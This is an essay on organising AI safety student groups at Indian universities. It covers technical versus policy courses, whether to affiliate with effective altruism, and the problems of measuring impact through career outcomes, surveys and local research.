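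If ten people finish a campus group's course each year and each has a 5 per cent chance of changing careers, the group can expect one career change every two years on average. In any given year, there is about a 60 per cent chance (0.95^10) that nobody changes careers. A funder who closed the group after one such year would have almost no evidence of whether it worked.

### Technical work, policy or both

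Technical training draws on the large supply of technical talent that the Indian organisers see in the country. It can lead to a paper, and students can show code to a foreign mentor who has never heard of their college. But it requires more time and better teachers. Participants in UBC's ARENA course met for four hours a week over seven weeks and got only halfway through the first part of the curriculum.

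Policy courses are open to students of law, economics and public administration, and Georgia Tech's policy courses kept more of their participants. Such courses may also suit the field's needs. *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised* (2025) argues that most training programmes select and produce researchers, leaving too few people for advocacy and running organisations. Covarrubias likewise says the biggest shortage is of generalists, meaning people who can run projects and organisations. However, India has few policy jobs focused on advanced AI. UBC could not find anyone to lead a proper governance course, and its drop-in policy group averaged about five people.

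Some American universities, including Yale, have separate clubs for technical AI safety and AI policy. Yale's policy club admitted more than 40 students to its six-week course in autumn 2025, according to Yale Daily News' *AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and classrooms*. In *Reflections on building an AI policy student group* (2026), one founder explains that they concentrated on policy because the American government needs more well-informed people regulating AI. Indian ministries need such people too, but a student policy club is a less direct route into them because most senior civil servants enter through a general examination.

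Three organisers would be too few to run two clubs, but they could teach everyone the same introductory material for four weeks and then let each participant choose a technical or a policy project. The group would also have to decide how much time to give to present harms. The UBC group began with a broad definition of safety and attracted many students, but most of them wanted to discuss bias and deepfakes. The founders cared more about extinction risks and ended up in a "tug-of-war" with their members. A group that has chosen the broad sense doesn't have this problem, but one that wants to do narrow-sense work should say so in its first announcement, even if fewer people come.

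### Whether to affiliate with effective altruism

Affiliation with the effective altruism movement gives a new group contacts, experienced advisers and sometimes its first members. The founders of the UBC group looked for teammates partly through the effective altruism club, and the founder of AI Safety India started with an effective altruism group in Agartala. The movement has also supplied much of the money for work on catastrophic risk.

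A link to effective altruism can harm a group's reputation and recruitment. Some students interested in AI may avoid a group attached to a movement they dislike or have never heard of. Others may associate the movement with the collapse of FTX or suspect a foreign agenda. In the 2024 vote, three or four organisers thought joint social events with the campus effective altruism club were fine, while nine disagreed. The founders of Oxford's safety group launched it as part of an AI society and thought this worked well, although they have since changed their minds about other parts of their approach.

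The choice also affects funding. Pathfinder is only for groups focused on AI safety or policy, and Kairos sends effective altruism groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism. A group with an independent name can still depend on money linked to the movement, because Kairos gets its own money from a funder with ties to it.

On most Indian campuses, an AI safety group seems better off being independent of effective altruism and holding an occasional joint event. It can still take advice from the movement without asking every member to join the movement. It should state on its website who funds it, since students who find out later may feel misled. Where there is already an active effective altruism group, starting inside it and separating after a year could be easier than recruiting a team from scratch.

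### Careers or local research as success

Career moves are the usual measure because groups want people to work on the problem and because donors can compare the totals. Covarrubias reports that about 80 people took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after going through Kairos's programmes. An AI agent searched for former participants' current jobs, and staff checked the results. Kairos believes it was the main influence on many of these people, but its count has no comparison group. A September 2026 audit of 17 AI safety training programmes found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants.

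Member surveys can also mislead. UBC asked participants how much they agreed, on a five-point scale, that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average rose from 3.41 at the first session to 3.69 at the last, but the number of answers fell from 22 to 16. If the six missing people had averaged about 2.7 at the start, the whole increase could have come from less interested students dropping out.

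Counting careers also rewards a group for sending people away. A student who joins a laboratory in London counts as a success, even if the next students in Chennai lose their only mentor. Some people object to counting certain jobs. One commenter on Kairos's plans asked whether training more safety researchers might help AI companies build dangerous systems faster. Another replied that safety work is so neglected that training one more safety researcher could be worthwhile even if it also accidentally produced one capabilities researcher.

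Local research produces work that others in the country can use, such as a Tamil test set or an analysis of a draft law. It also gives members the quick feedback that the Indian organisers recommend. However, students can write a weak paper that nobody reads, and a group judged by its papers may choose easy topics. Some of a group's value may also not appear in its publications. *The Short Timelines Strategy* claims that the most impactful careers from student groups have often been the organisers' own. If that is right, founders should keep some time for their own research while running the group.

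Each year, a campus group could list, without much work, which members took safety jobs, where they live and whether they still mentor anyone, along with any research that someone outside the group has used. If it has more applicants than places, it could ask permission to follow up a year later with those it rejected. The Indian organisers found that people seldom fill in surveys even after five to ten reminders, so a short call or a look at public profiles would probably tell the group more. One campus would have too few people to compare members with rejected applicants reliably, but ten groups that asked the same questions could begin to do so.
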